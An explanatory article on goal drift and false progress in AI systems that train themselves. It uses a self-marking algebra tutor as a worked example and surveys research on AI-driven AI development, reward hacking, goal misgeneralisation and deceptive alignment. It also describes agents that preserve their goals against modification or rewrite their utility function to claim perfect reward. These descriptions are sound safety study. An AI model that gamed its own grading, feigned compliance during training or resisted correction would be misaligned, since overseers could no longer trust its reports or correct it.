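# Goal drift and self-deception in AI systems that train themselves

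## What can go wrong when an AI system trains itself?

A self-improving AI system, whose own outputs or decisions shape the training, prompts or code of its next version, can develop two faults called goal drift and false progress. Goal drift is a gradual shift in the system's behaviour away from the goals its designers intended, over many updates or a long run of work. False progress occurs when the system's own measure of success rises while its real success stays the same or falls. Either can occur alone, but each can make the other worse.

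The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". By the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb. EURISKO already had trouble with drift. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's success depended heavily on its user, who read the outputs and removed the unproductive changes by hand.

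A model, in present-day systems, is a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine which outputs are likely, and training means adjusting those numbers. A reward is a number that scores an output. In a reinforcement-learning update, the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that attempts like the better-scoring ones become more likely. In its simplest form the shift is

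Δθ = η · (r − r̄) · ∇ log p(a | q)

where θ stands for the weights, q for the question, a for the attempt, r for its reward, r̄ for the average reward across attempts and η for the size of the step. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that attempt more probable. Whether the attempt was any good enters the formula only through r. A person can supply r, or a test that a computer runs, or a judge, meaning a model or program that scores outputs inside the improvement loop.

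### The improvement loop

One turn of the loop looks like this:

Sₖ₊₁ = U(Sₖ, aₖ, fₖ)

Sₖ is version k of the system, aₖ its attempt at a task, fₖ the feedback on that attempt, and U the procedure that turns these into the next version. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use a similar rule but give U its own version number, because some systems also rewrite the procedure that improves them. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for those systems. A model can get better at algebra every week under a fixed training script without any change in its ability to produce further improvements.

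Four parts of S can change: the model's weights, a memory of notes from earlier work, a set of tools such as a calculator or a script the model wrote last week, and a workflow, which is the prompts and control logic that determine what happens and in what order. Self-training means changing the weights using data or rewards that the model itself produced. Ren and colleagues call the other three parts the scaffold, and observe that changes to it are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. An engineer can delete a bad note from a memory file, but a bad habit in the weights isn't stored in a single line that they could delete.

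The feedback f matters at least as much as the part that changes. Feedback from a person or a physical test stays fixed while the system changes. When the system's own model acts as judge, the feedback is fₖ = Jₖ(aₖ). The judge J then has the same version number as what it scores, so an update that changes the answers may also change how they are scored. The alternative is an external check, meaning evidence of success that the system being improved can neither write nor alter.

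Working systems fall between these two. Liu and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, which makes up its own reasoning tasks but verifies them by running code, and R-Zero, which alternates between training a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that answers them. They also report that models correcting their own work without outside help can fail to improve it or even make it worse, but that reliably identifying the errors can improve the revisions.

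### Three things "goal" can mean

When people say that an AI system's goal has changed, they may be referring to any of three things. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve. The training signal is the measurable quantity that updates push up, such as a reward or a test score. The learned goal is the outcome that the trained system's behaviour tends to bring about. A model may behave too inconsistently to have a learned goal, and the term makes no claim about wishes or inner experience.

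Suppose a language model works as a mathematics tutor that writes its own algebra problems, answers them and marks the answers. The designers want complete and correct solutions from which a student can learn. The training signal is the share of answers that pass the tutor's own marking. The learned goal is what the tutor aims for after training, which an observer can discover only from its behaviour, preferably on problems where its marking would pass an incomplete solution or fail a complete one.

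In these terms, goal drift is movement of the learned goal away from the intended one. For false progress, write Mₖ for version k's own measure of success and Vₖ for its real success at the intended goal. False progress occurs when M goes up from one version to the next and V does not. (Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, two better-known failures, also involve mismatches among the three senses of "goal".)

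### Two rounds with the tutor

After each round, a training script keeps the answers that passed the tutor's marking and trains the tutor to produce more like them. This approach is common. For example, STaR, an early self-training method that Liu and colleagues discuss, has a model generate reasoning, filters it and trains the model on what remains.

The tutor marks an answer by substituting it into the equation and comparing the two sides. For the equation x² = 5x, this catches a wrong answer like x = 4. It misses the classic mistake of dividing both sides by x, which gives x = 5 and loses the other solution, x = 0, because 5 does satisfy the equation. The marking step is also built to check a single number, so it rejects the complete answer, "x = 0 or x = 5", one time in five.

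Suppose the tutor sets itself 100 equations of this kind. In round one it gives 70 complete answers and 30 that contain only the 5. All 30 short answers pass, and so do 56 of the complete ones. The tutor therefore scores itself at 86%, but its real success rate is 70%. The damage comes when the tutor trains on the 86 passing answers, because 30 of them, about 35%, are short.

If the new version reproduces that mix, round two yields about 65 complete answers and 35 short ones. Of these, 52 complete answers and all 35 short ones pass, so the tutor's score rises slightly to 87% even though its real success has dropped to 65%. Short answers now make up about 40% of the second batch of training data, and version three learns to give them.

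| Version of the tutor | Real success | Tutor's own score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
| 2 | 65% | 87% | 22 points |
| 3 | 60% | 88% | 28 points |
| 11, if nothing intervenes | 20% | 96% | 76 points |

In the table, each round multiplies the odds of a short answer by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so ten rounds multiply them by about nine. In actual training, a new version seldom copies its data exactly, and other training material could slow or reverse the shift toward short answers. A teacher who worked through 20 of these equations by hand would also expect to find about six short answers in the first round, which should be enough to stop the process.

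The scores cannot show whether the tutor's goal has drifted or it has just forgotten some algebra. One test is to ask it for all solutions. If it gives both roots, it still has the skill, and the target of its ordinary answers has shifted from a complete solution to one tidy number that satisfies the equation. If it does not, loss of skill is the simpler explanation.

The example also shows how each fault can cause the other. False progress causes drift when undeserved marks select the next round's training data. Drift can then create more false progress, because the same weights answer the problems and mark them. Suppose that training on short answers raises the share of complete answers the tutor rejects from 20% to 30%. The odds of a short answer then grow by a factor of 1.43 per round. The tutor's own score would dip at first, then climb as complete answers became rare. If the script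 also rewards the tutor for writing problems that earn high marks, the tutor will write more of the kinds of equations it marks too generously.

Either fault can still occur without the other. If the marking step grows more lenient while the answers stay the same, the system shows false progress but hasn't drifted. A tutor can also drift without anyone being misled, if its answers shift while a fixed outside exam records the falling score.

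### How much of AI development AI does now

No company has yet handed the whole process of building a model over to a model, but models now do large parts of it. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

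The change is just as large on research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test: make a small training program run as fast as possible while it still passes its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had recovered in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

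Some of these figures also depend on a judge model from the same family as the model being judged. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months, but a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded. In a separate test of 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, a Claude judge preferred the best model's suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic checked this test for bias using 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't always favor models from its own family, but it could still have a subtler bias. Claude also reviews every proposed change to the codebase, much of which Claude wrote.

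Staff estimates need similar caution. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers (METR, 2026). In METR's own survey (METR, 2026), the median estimates were a tripling of speed but only a 1.4- to twofold rise in the value of the work, and METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup.

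METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is better evidence, because outsiders with access to internal data carried it out. Over eleven weeks they examined benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

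That number is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The claim also covers only "well-specified" tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade, and METR is unsure how far the gain extends to messier work. Readers can't check the reasoning for themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

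How much of the speed-up comes from AI is even less certain. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this compute brings AI's share below half. Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra compute, since Tadepalli also says that AI's help makes that compute worth buying.

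Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same report: if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold, because their labour is only one input. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence, calls the figure very uncertain.

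Anthropic says that people still choose which problems to work on in its AI research, decide which results to believe and judge when to abandon an approach. The company said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. According to Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), this means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would hold progress back. If AI systems do begin to train their successors without people, Anthropic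 thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one model to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control of them.

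## How does goal drift differ from goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking and deceptive alignment?

Before AI systems did much of their own training, researchers had described three ways a trained system can end up pursuing the wrong goal: goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking and deceptive alignment. Each can look like goal drift from the outside, and each can be involved in it. Telling them apart is still useful because they have different remedies. For example, better marking doesn't help if an AI tutor learned the wrong goal from correct marks.

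### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system in a new situation competently pursues a wrong goal that fitted its training situations. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always worked as well as going for the coin in training.

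The reward in this experiment was correct throughout, but the training levels gave the agent no way to tell the two goals apart. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues define the failure by comparing two explanations of τ, the path an agent takes through a new environment. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability if the agent is a "device" with no goal, averaged over possible devices. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns a low reward in the new environment and, on average,

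p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition is only partly formal because it does not specify what counts as a low reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system and adds the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. "Capable" here means that a little tuning or prompting would bring the skill out. An agent that no longer knows how to reach a coin does not meet this condition. A useful check, reported in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), is to score the agent on the suspected wrong goal as well. A low score on the intended goal and a high score on the wrong one rule out simple incompetence.

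Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained models on school maths problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B picked A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% without the biased training. Some larger models in the study barely changed.

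The models could often still do the maths. On 66% of all questions, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option even though its written reasoning supported the correct answer, as assessed by a judge model. A simpler check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning, put the share at 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but on either measure the model had kept some of its skill and learned to answer by position.

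A weaker example comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), where a key that opened nothing still influenced an agent's choice of route through a grid. The researchers suspect the agent learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. But where both routes are equally short, a preference for keys doesn't make the agent's path any longer, so this is a stray preference that could cause goal misgeneralisation elsewhere.

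### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training signal in a way that does not serve the intended goal. In one boat-racing game, an AI player drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The reward itself was flawed because it measured something other than racing.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely use one reward as a stand-in, or proxy, for another. Let π and π′ be two policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and let J₁ and J₂ be the total reward that a policy can expect under the proxy and under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if some two policies satisfy

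J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A switch from π to π′ then looks like progress and makes things worse. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value at 2. This proxy is hackable because it ranks the worse result higher. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

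Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can adopt any policy, including ones that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be useless because one of the two rewards is constant. But for any finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition, according to their second theorem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and corrects.

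The definition is strict because a single bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

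The algebra tutor fails the strict test badly. If c is the share of complete answers among its complete and short ones, its real success is c. Its own score is 1 − 0.2c, because its marking accepts every short answer but rejects one complete answer in five, so the score rises whenever real success falls. In less extreme cases the harm can take time to appear. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. A few good early rounds are therefore weak evidence that a training signal is safe.

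### Deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned system behaves as its designers want during training to protect a different goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but it has learned to want corner B. It will make five runs, and the designers will update it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, the update will replace its goal and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it will keep its goal and can go to B on the other three.

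Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this behaviour:

- The system's goal extends across updates. Otherwise it has no reason to care what an update does to later versions.
- The system understands that training selects it for some objective, and has an idea of what that objective is. Otherwise it sees no reason to give up anything now.
- The system expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something it does. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

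A self-improving system that marks its own work may be able to meet the last condition even if its updates never stop. It could remove the threat to its goal by giving high marks to whatever preserves that goal.

Deceptive alignment also makes goal drift less likely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that once a system cooperates fully with training, its real goal has little effect on its outputs, so training puts little pressure on that goal and it becomes effectively fixed, "excepting random drift". Goal drift can still lead to deceptive alignment. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes goal misgeneralisation as the source of a motive for deception, and a drifted goal could supply the same motive.

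The evidence for deceptive alignment is mostly argument, but Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, cite a 2024 study that observed Claude 3 Opus covertly pursuing a conflicting goal.

### Two different gaps

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) separates drift from deception by where the mismatch lies. In its thought experiment, two owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. The drifted AI gardener has come to think of beauty as symmetry, and proudly shows its owner imported tulips planted in hexagons. The deceptive one wants a garden that takes little effort to run. It plants native flowers when its owner visits and replaces them with plain grass afterwards.

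Young writes H for the human's intended goal, A for the system's actual goal, B for its behaviour, and O for whether anyone is observing it (1 for yes, 0 for no). Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much one learns about X by knowing Y. In goal drift, the actual goal carries much less information about the intended goal than it could:

I(H;A) ≪ the entropy of H

where the entropy of H is the most that I(H;A) could be. In deception, behaviour reveals much less about the actual goal when someone is watching:

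I(A;B | O=1) ≪ I(A;B | O=0)

A model that flatters its users may have acquired a goal of pleasing them, or it may know it shouldn't flatter them and do so anyway because it expects a reward. Its answers under observation can be identical in both cases. To learn more, a researcher has to either change whether the model appears to be under observation or examine its internals.

The formulas are much harder to use as measurements. Nobody can read A directly from a large language model, and Young acknowledges that real goals are more complicated than a single variable. He proposes starting with a simple grid world in which an agent can collect a secret kind of item that gives reward only outside evaluation. Even a perfect measurement of A would not show whether a system shares its designers' goals. Mutual information measures only how strongly two variables are associated, so a system that always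 pursued the exact opposite of its designers' wishes would get a perfect score.

Young's account is also static, as he says. A system that had the wrong goal from the start satisfies his formula for drift, and so does one that acquired it over fifty updates. His "goal drift" therefore includes much of what Langosco and Shah call goal misgeneralisation.

Arike and colleagues measured drift as a change over time within one long run. They told language models to manage a simulated investment fund for profit or for low emissions, then sent news and emails that favoured the other aim. They scored drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went to stocks that matched the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. When the models had a plainly worded instruction to seek profit, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. Telling them that profit was their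 "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps of similar pressure. But when they gave these models the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Neither study changed any model's weights, so the drift came from the models' context. A self-improving system that passes notes from version to version could pass on a wrong goal in the same way.

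### What self-training adds

Ordinary training leaves the data D and the judge J alone. In self-training, one or both change with the model:

Ordinary training: θₖ₊₁ = T(θₖ; D, J)

Full self-training: θₖ₊₁ = T(θₖ; Dₖ, Jₖ), where Dₖ and Jₖ depend on θₖ

Here T is the training procedure and θₖ are the weights of version k. A wrong goal can now affect which problems the next version trains on and which answers earn a reward. In the simplest case, a model earns a reward for giving the answer it already gives most often.

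*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes part of this problem. "Auto-induced distributional shift" occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as when a recommendation system's choices alter users' tastes or drive some users away. The paper shows in a toy setting that some learning algorithms exploit such shifts to improve their performance.

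Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Then it became good enough to clear the forest, and its reward fell almost to zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could not recover.

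The agent recovered in the first version because an accurate reward signalled that something had gone wrong. A system that grades itself may lose that warning, since its judge can change along with its behaviour.

A model that trains itself may also lack the data it needs to recover. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models 200 more training steps on questions with shuffled options. Some models recovered well, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of questions from other subjects. The researchers supplied the shuffled questions, but if a model writes its own questions and always puts the correct answer first, nothing in the training loop will correct the bias.

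### The tutor that came to prefer easy problems

Suppose the tutor's marking is now accurate, but it writes its own practice problems. The designers wanted these to suit each student. In version 1, half the problems are one-step equations like x + 3 = 7 and half are quadratics. The tutor answers 95% of the easy problems and 55% of the hard ones correctly, so it scores 75%. By version 10, 90% of its problems are easy, and its score has risen to 91% even if it is no better at algebra.

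This could be called reward hacking. The training signal is the share of correct answers, and the system can raise it simply by writing easier problems. Each answer is still marked correctly, but the overall score no longer measures what the designers care about.

Goal misgeneralisation would arise differently. Suppose human teachers rated the tutor's first problems, and rightly preferred easy ones because all their students were beginners. In training, the easy problems were then also the suitable ones, just as the coin was at the end of the level, and the tutor learned to aim for easy problems instead of suitable ones. This mistake would show as soon as the tutor met an advanced class, without any further training.

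A deceptively aligned tutor would probably write suitable problems while the designers could still update it, and easy ones once it no longer expected an update. The designers instead saw an open slide towards easy problems during training, which is evidence against deception, though a deceptive system that misjudged its situation might reveal itself early.

Calling the case goal drift means that version 1 would have given advanced students suitable problems and version 10 would not. This describes a change without identifying its cause. The cause could well be reward hacking, in which case both diagnoses are correct. Alternatively, the tutor may have lost the ability to write quadratics.

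| Possible diagnosis | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Score all versions with the same judge on the same problems | Most of the apparent gain disappears |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Give the restored version 1 an advanced class | It already writes problems that are too easy |
| Goal drift | Give versions 1 to 10 the same advanced class | Later versions write more problems that are too easy |
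| Deceptive alignment | Vary the signs that someone is watching or that an update will follow | The choice of problems changes with those signs |
| Loss of skill | Ask outright for a quadratic | The tutor cannot write one |

The designers have to freeze the problems as well as the judge. The marking is accurate, so version 1's judge would also give version 10 a score of 91% on version 10's own easy problems. The designers can also continue the training with a frozen judge. If the slide towards easy problems continues, changes in the judge were not needed to cause it.

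Restoring version 1 shows when the preference appeared. Rerunning the loop several times from version 1 would show whether it pushes every run the same way or the first result was partly chance. Further training is a poor substitute for restoring an old version. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most in two stages with different targets. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. A drifted tutor retrained on good problems may therefore end up with different preferences from version 1.

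Changing the task distribution is the most direct way to expose a wrong goal, but the result depends on which tasks the researchers try. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that could answer as "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. Training on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, although the two sets differed only in their labels. Training had selected Alice, so the model refused the B questions, which could be mistaken for a loss of skill.

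The same researchers built a model whose behaviour depended on the year given in a task. After training on tasks from 2025, it performed badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not fix its performance on 2027 tasks. These models were deliberately artificial, but they show that a system can pass every test its designers have thought of and fail on a new kind of task.

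Tests for deception have a similar weakness. If the tutor behaves the same whether or not it seems to be observed, it may be honest, or it may have recognised the test.

### Is drift only the older failures repeated?

If reward hacking can cause each step of goal drift, the separate name may seem unnecessary, and researchers often don't distinguish the two terms. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent's failure to tell activity from progress as "isomorphic to reward hacking". *ANCHOR* (2026) applies both terms to agents that turn memories of past success into bad shortcuts.

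The boundaries between the older categories have never been clear either. *Pop quiz*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports how more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified two scenarios. Most classed the first as "outer" misalignment, roughly a fault in the reward, and almost all classed the second as "inner" misalignment, roughly a fault in what the system learned from it, although the second was the same scenario described in more detail.

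The objection is right about the tutor that gives incomplete answers. One flaw in its marking explains every round of its decline, and fixing it at the start would prevent the rest. Calling the decline "drift" gives an engineer a reason to look at the whole series of versions, but it does not identify a new cause.

Other cases fit the older terms less well. Barzdukas and colleagues analysed a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with a weight wᵢ and an average reward rᵢ. Training raises or lowers the parameter behind each weight at a rate of wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward of the mixture. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight grows faster while worse policies remain. A slight preference for easy problems could grow in this way even if hard problems earned the same reward. Real models do not consist of fixed policies, however, and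 the Alignment Drift Hypothesis concerns whether small changes add up over many versions.

The objection is weakest when the judge changes too. Skalse and colleagues note that being unhackable is not a transitive relation: A may be unhackable relative to B, and B relative to C, while A is hackable relative to C. Their cleaning robot can show why this matters for self-improvement. Suppose its judge changes twice:

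| Judge | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each new judge is unhackable relative to the one before it, so an engineer who compared only neighbouring versions would never find a case where the new judge reversed the old one's ranking. Yet the last judge ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the original gives the bedroom and kitchen twice the value of the attic. The engineer has to compare the last judge with the original to find the fault.

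## Would a rational agent change its own goals or fool its own senses?

The algebra tutor drifts because of how a script trains it. Older theory instead considers an agent that understands its own workings, can rewrite them, and picks whichever action best serves its goal. Such an agent could give itself an easier goal or feed itself false reports of success. Whether it would do either depends on how it values the future.

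Most of this theory describes a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Saying that the agent "prefers" one action to another means only that the first has a higher total.

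### The argument for goal preservation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would protect its utility function from change. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called this tendency a "drive", meaning something that will be present unless designers counteract it. His argument, which he set out more simply in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), has five steps:

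1. The system takes the actions it expects to achieve its goal best.
2. Some of those actions change its own software or hardware, which affects everything it does afterwards.
3. The system can predict that a later version with a different goal would pursue that different goal.
4. It judges that future by the goal it has now.
5. A future spent on a different goal usually achieves less of the present one, so the system avoids changing its goal.

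Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would destroy books instead of collecting them, which would be a disaster by its present goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) also describes a less hostile change, in which a chess robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

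A rational agent might still change its own goals in some cases. Its utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function is zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. It might also adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. A system facing destruction could accept a partial change of goal instead, and a very poor one might let a marketer pay to modify its goals.

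The argument also assumes that advanced systems behave like utility maximisers. Omohundro argues that they will because anything else wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. A system able to inspect itself would have reason to remove such faults before a competitor exploited them. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that people are intelligent without being utility maximisers, and that many make no effort to become more rational. That doesn't show that machines will be the same, but it is a good reason to doubt that the drive to become more rational is universal.

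*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) raises a more recent objection to step 4. It argues that abandoning a goal never violates means-end rationality. In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. On Monday she has not yet turned down any cake, and by Tuesday eating cake is no longer her goal, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time.

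Critics replied that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday, because she still has the goal then and gives up a means of achieving it, namely keeping it. The philosophers accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. They deny only that rationality requires it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals. One commenter put the disagreement into symbols. An agent could maximise the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), where V₀ is its current goal and sₜ is the state of the world at time t, or the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is its goal at time t. The first agent protects its current goal, while the second would like a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Both can plan perfectly well, so intelligence alone doesn't determine which kind a designer gets.

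### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this into mathematics. In their model every action has two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function its next version will use. In a parallel model, the second part is the next policy, πₜ₊₁, the rule for choosing later actions. An agent that picks uₜ₊₁ = uₜ keeps its current goal. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by allowing any rewrite at any time, so that a safety guarantee would also cover agents with fewer options.

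Let h be the history so far and h′ the history after the next action and observation. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and γ is a discount factor, also between 0 and 1, that makes later utility count for less. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for Q, the value of an action:

Hedonistic: Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ · V(h′; π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ · Vₜ(h′; π)]

Realistic: Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ · Vₜ(h′; πₜ₊₁)]

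E is the expected value, and V is the value of everything that follows if the policy after the semicolon chooses the actions. The subscript in Vₜ means that the present utility function still scores future steps. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores everything with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing the actions even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects a rewritten version of itself to act differently.

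In their chess example, an agent plays through a text interface. At each step it earns a reward between 0 and 1, based on whether its move was legal and whether someone has just won. Its designers expect it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, so the weights on all future steps add up to 10, and that honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step. Suppose also that once the agent has rewritten its goal it stops caring which moves it makes, and its play is then worth only 0.1 per step by the original standard. These numbers are illustrative, but the formulas give the following values if the agent can make a good move and submit the command in the same step:

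| Agent | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves its goal alone |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because it evaluates its future with the new utility function, which gives every step the maximum score. No plan can do better, since the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). This result, Theorem 14 in the paper, holds even if the agent correctly predicts how badly it will play afterwards, because it won't count that as a loss. In the worst case, the rewritten agent tries only to survive so that it keeps receiving perfect scores, and could be hard to stop.

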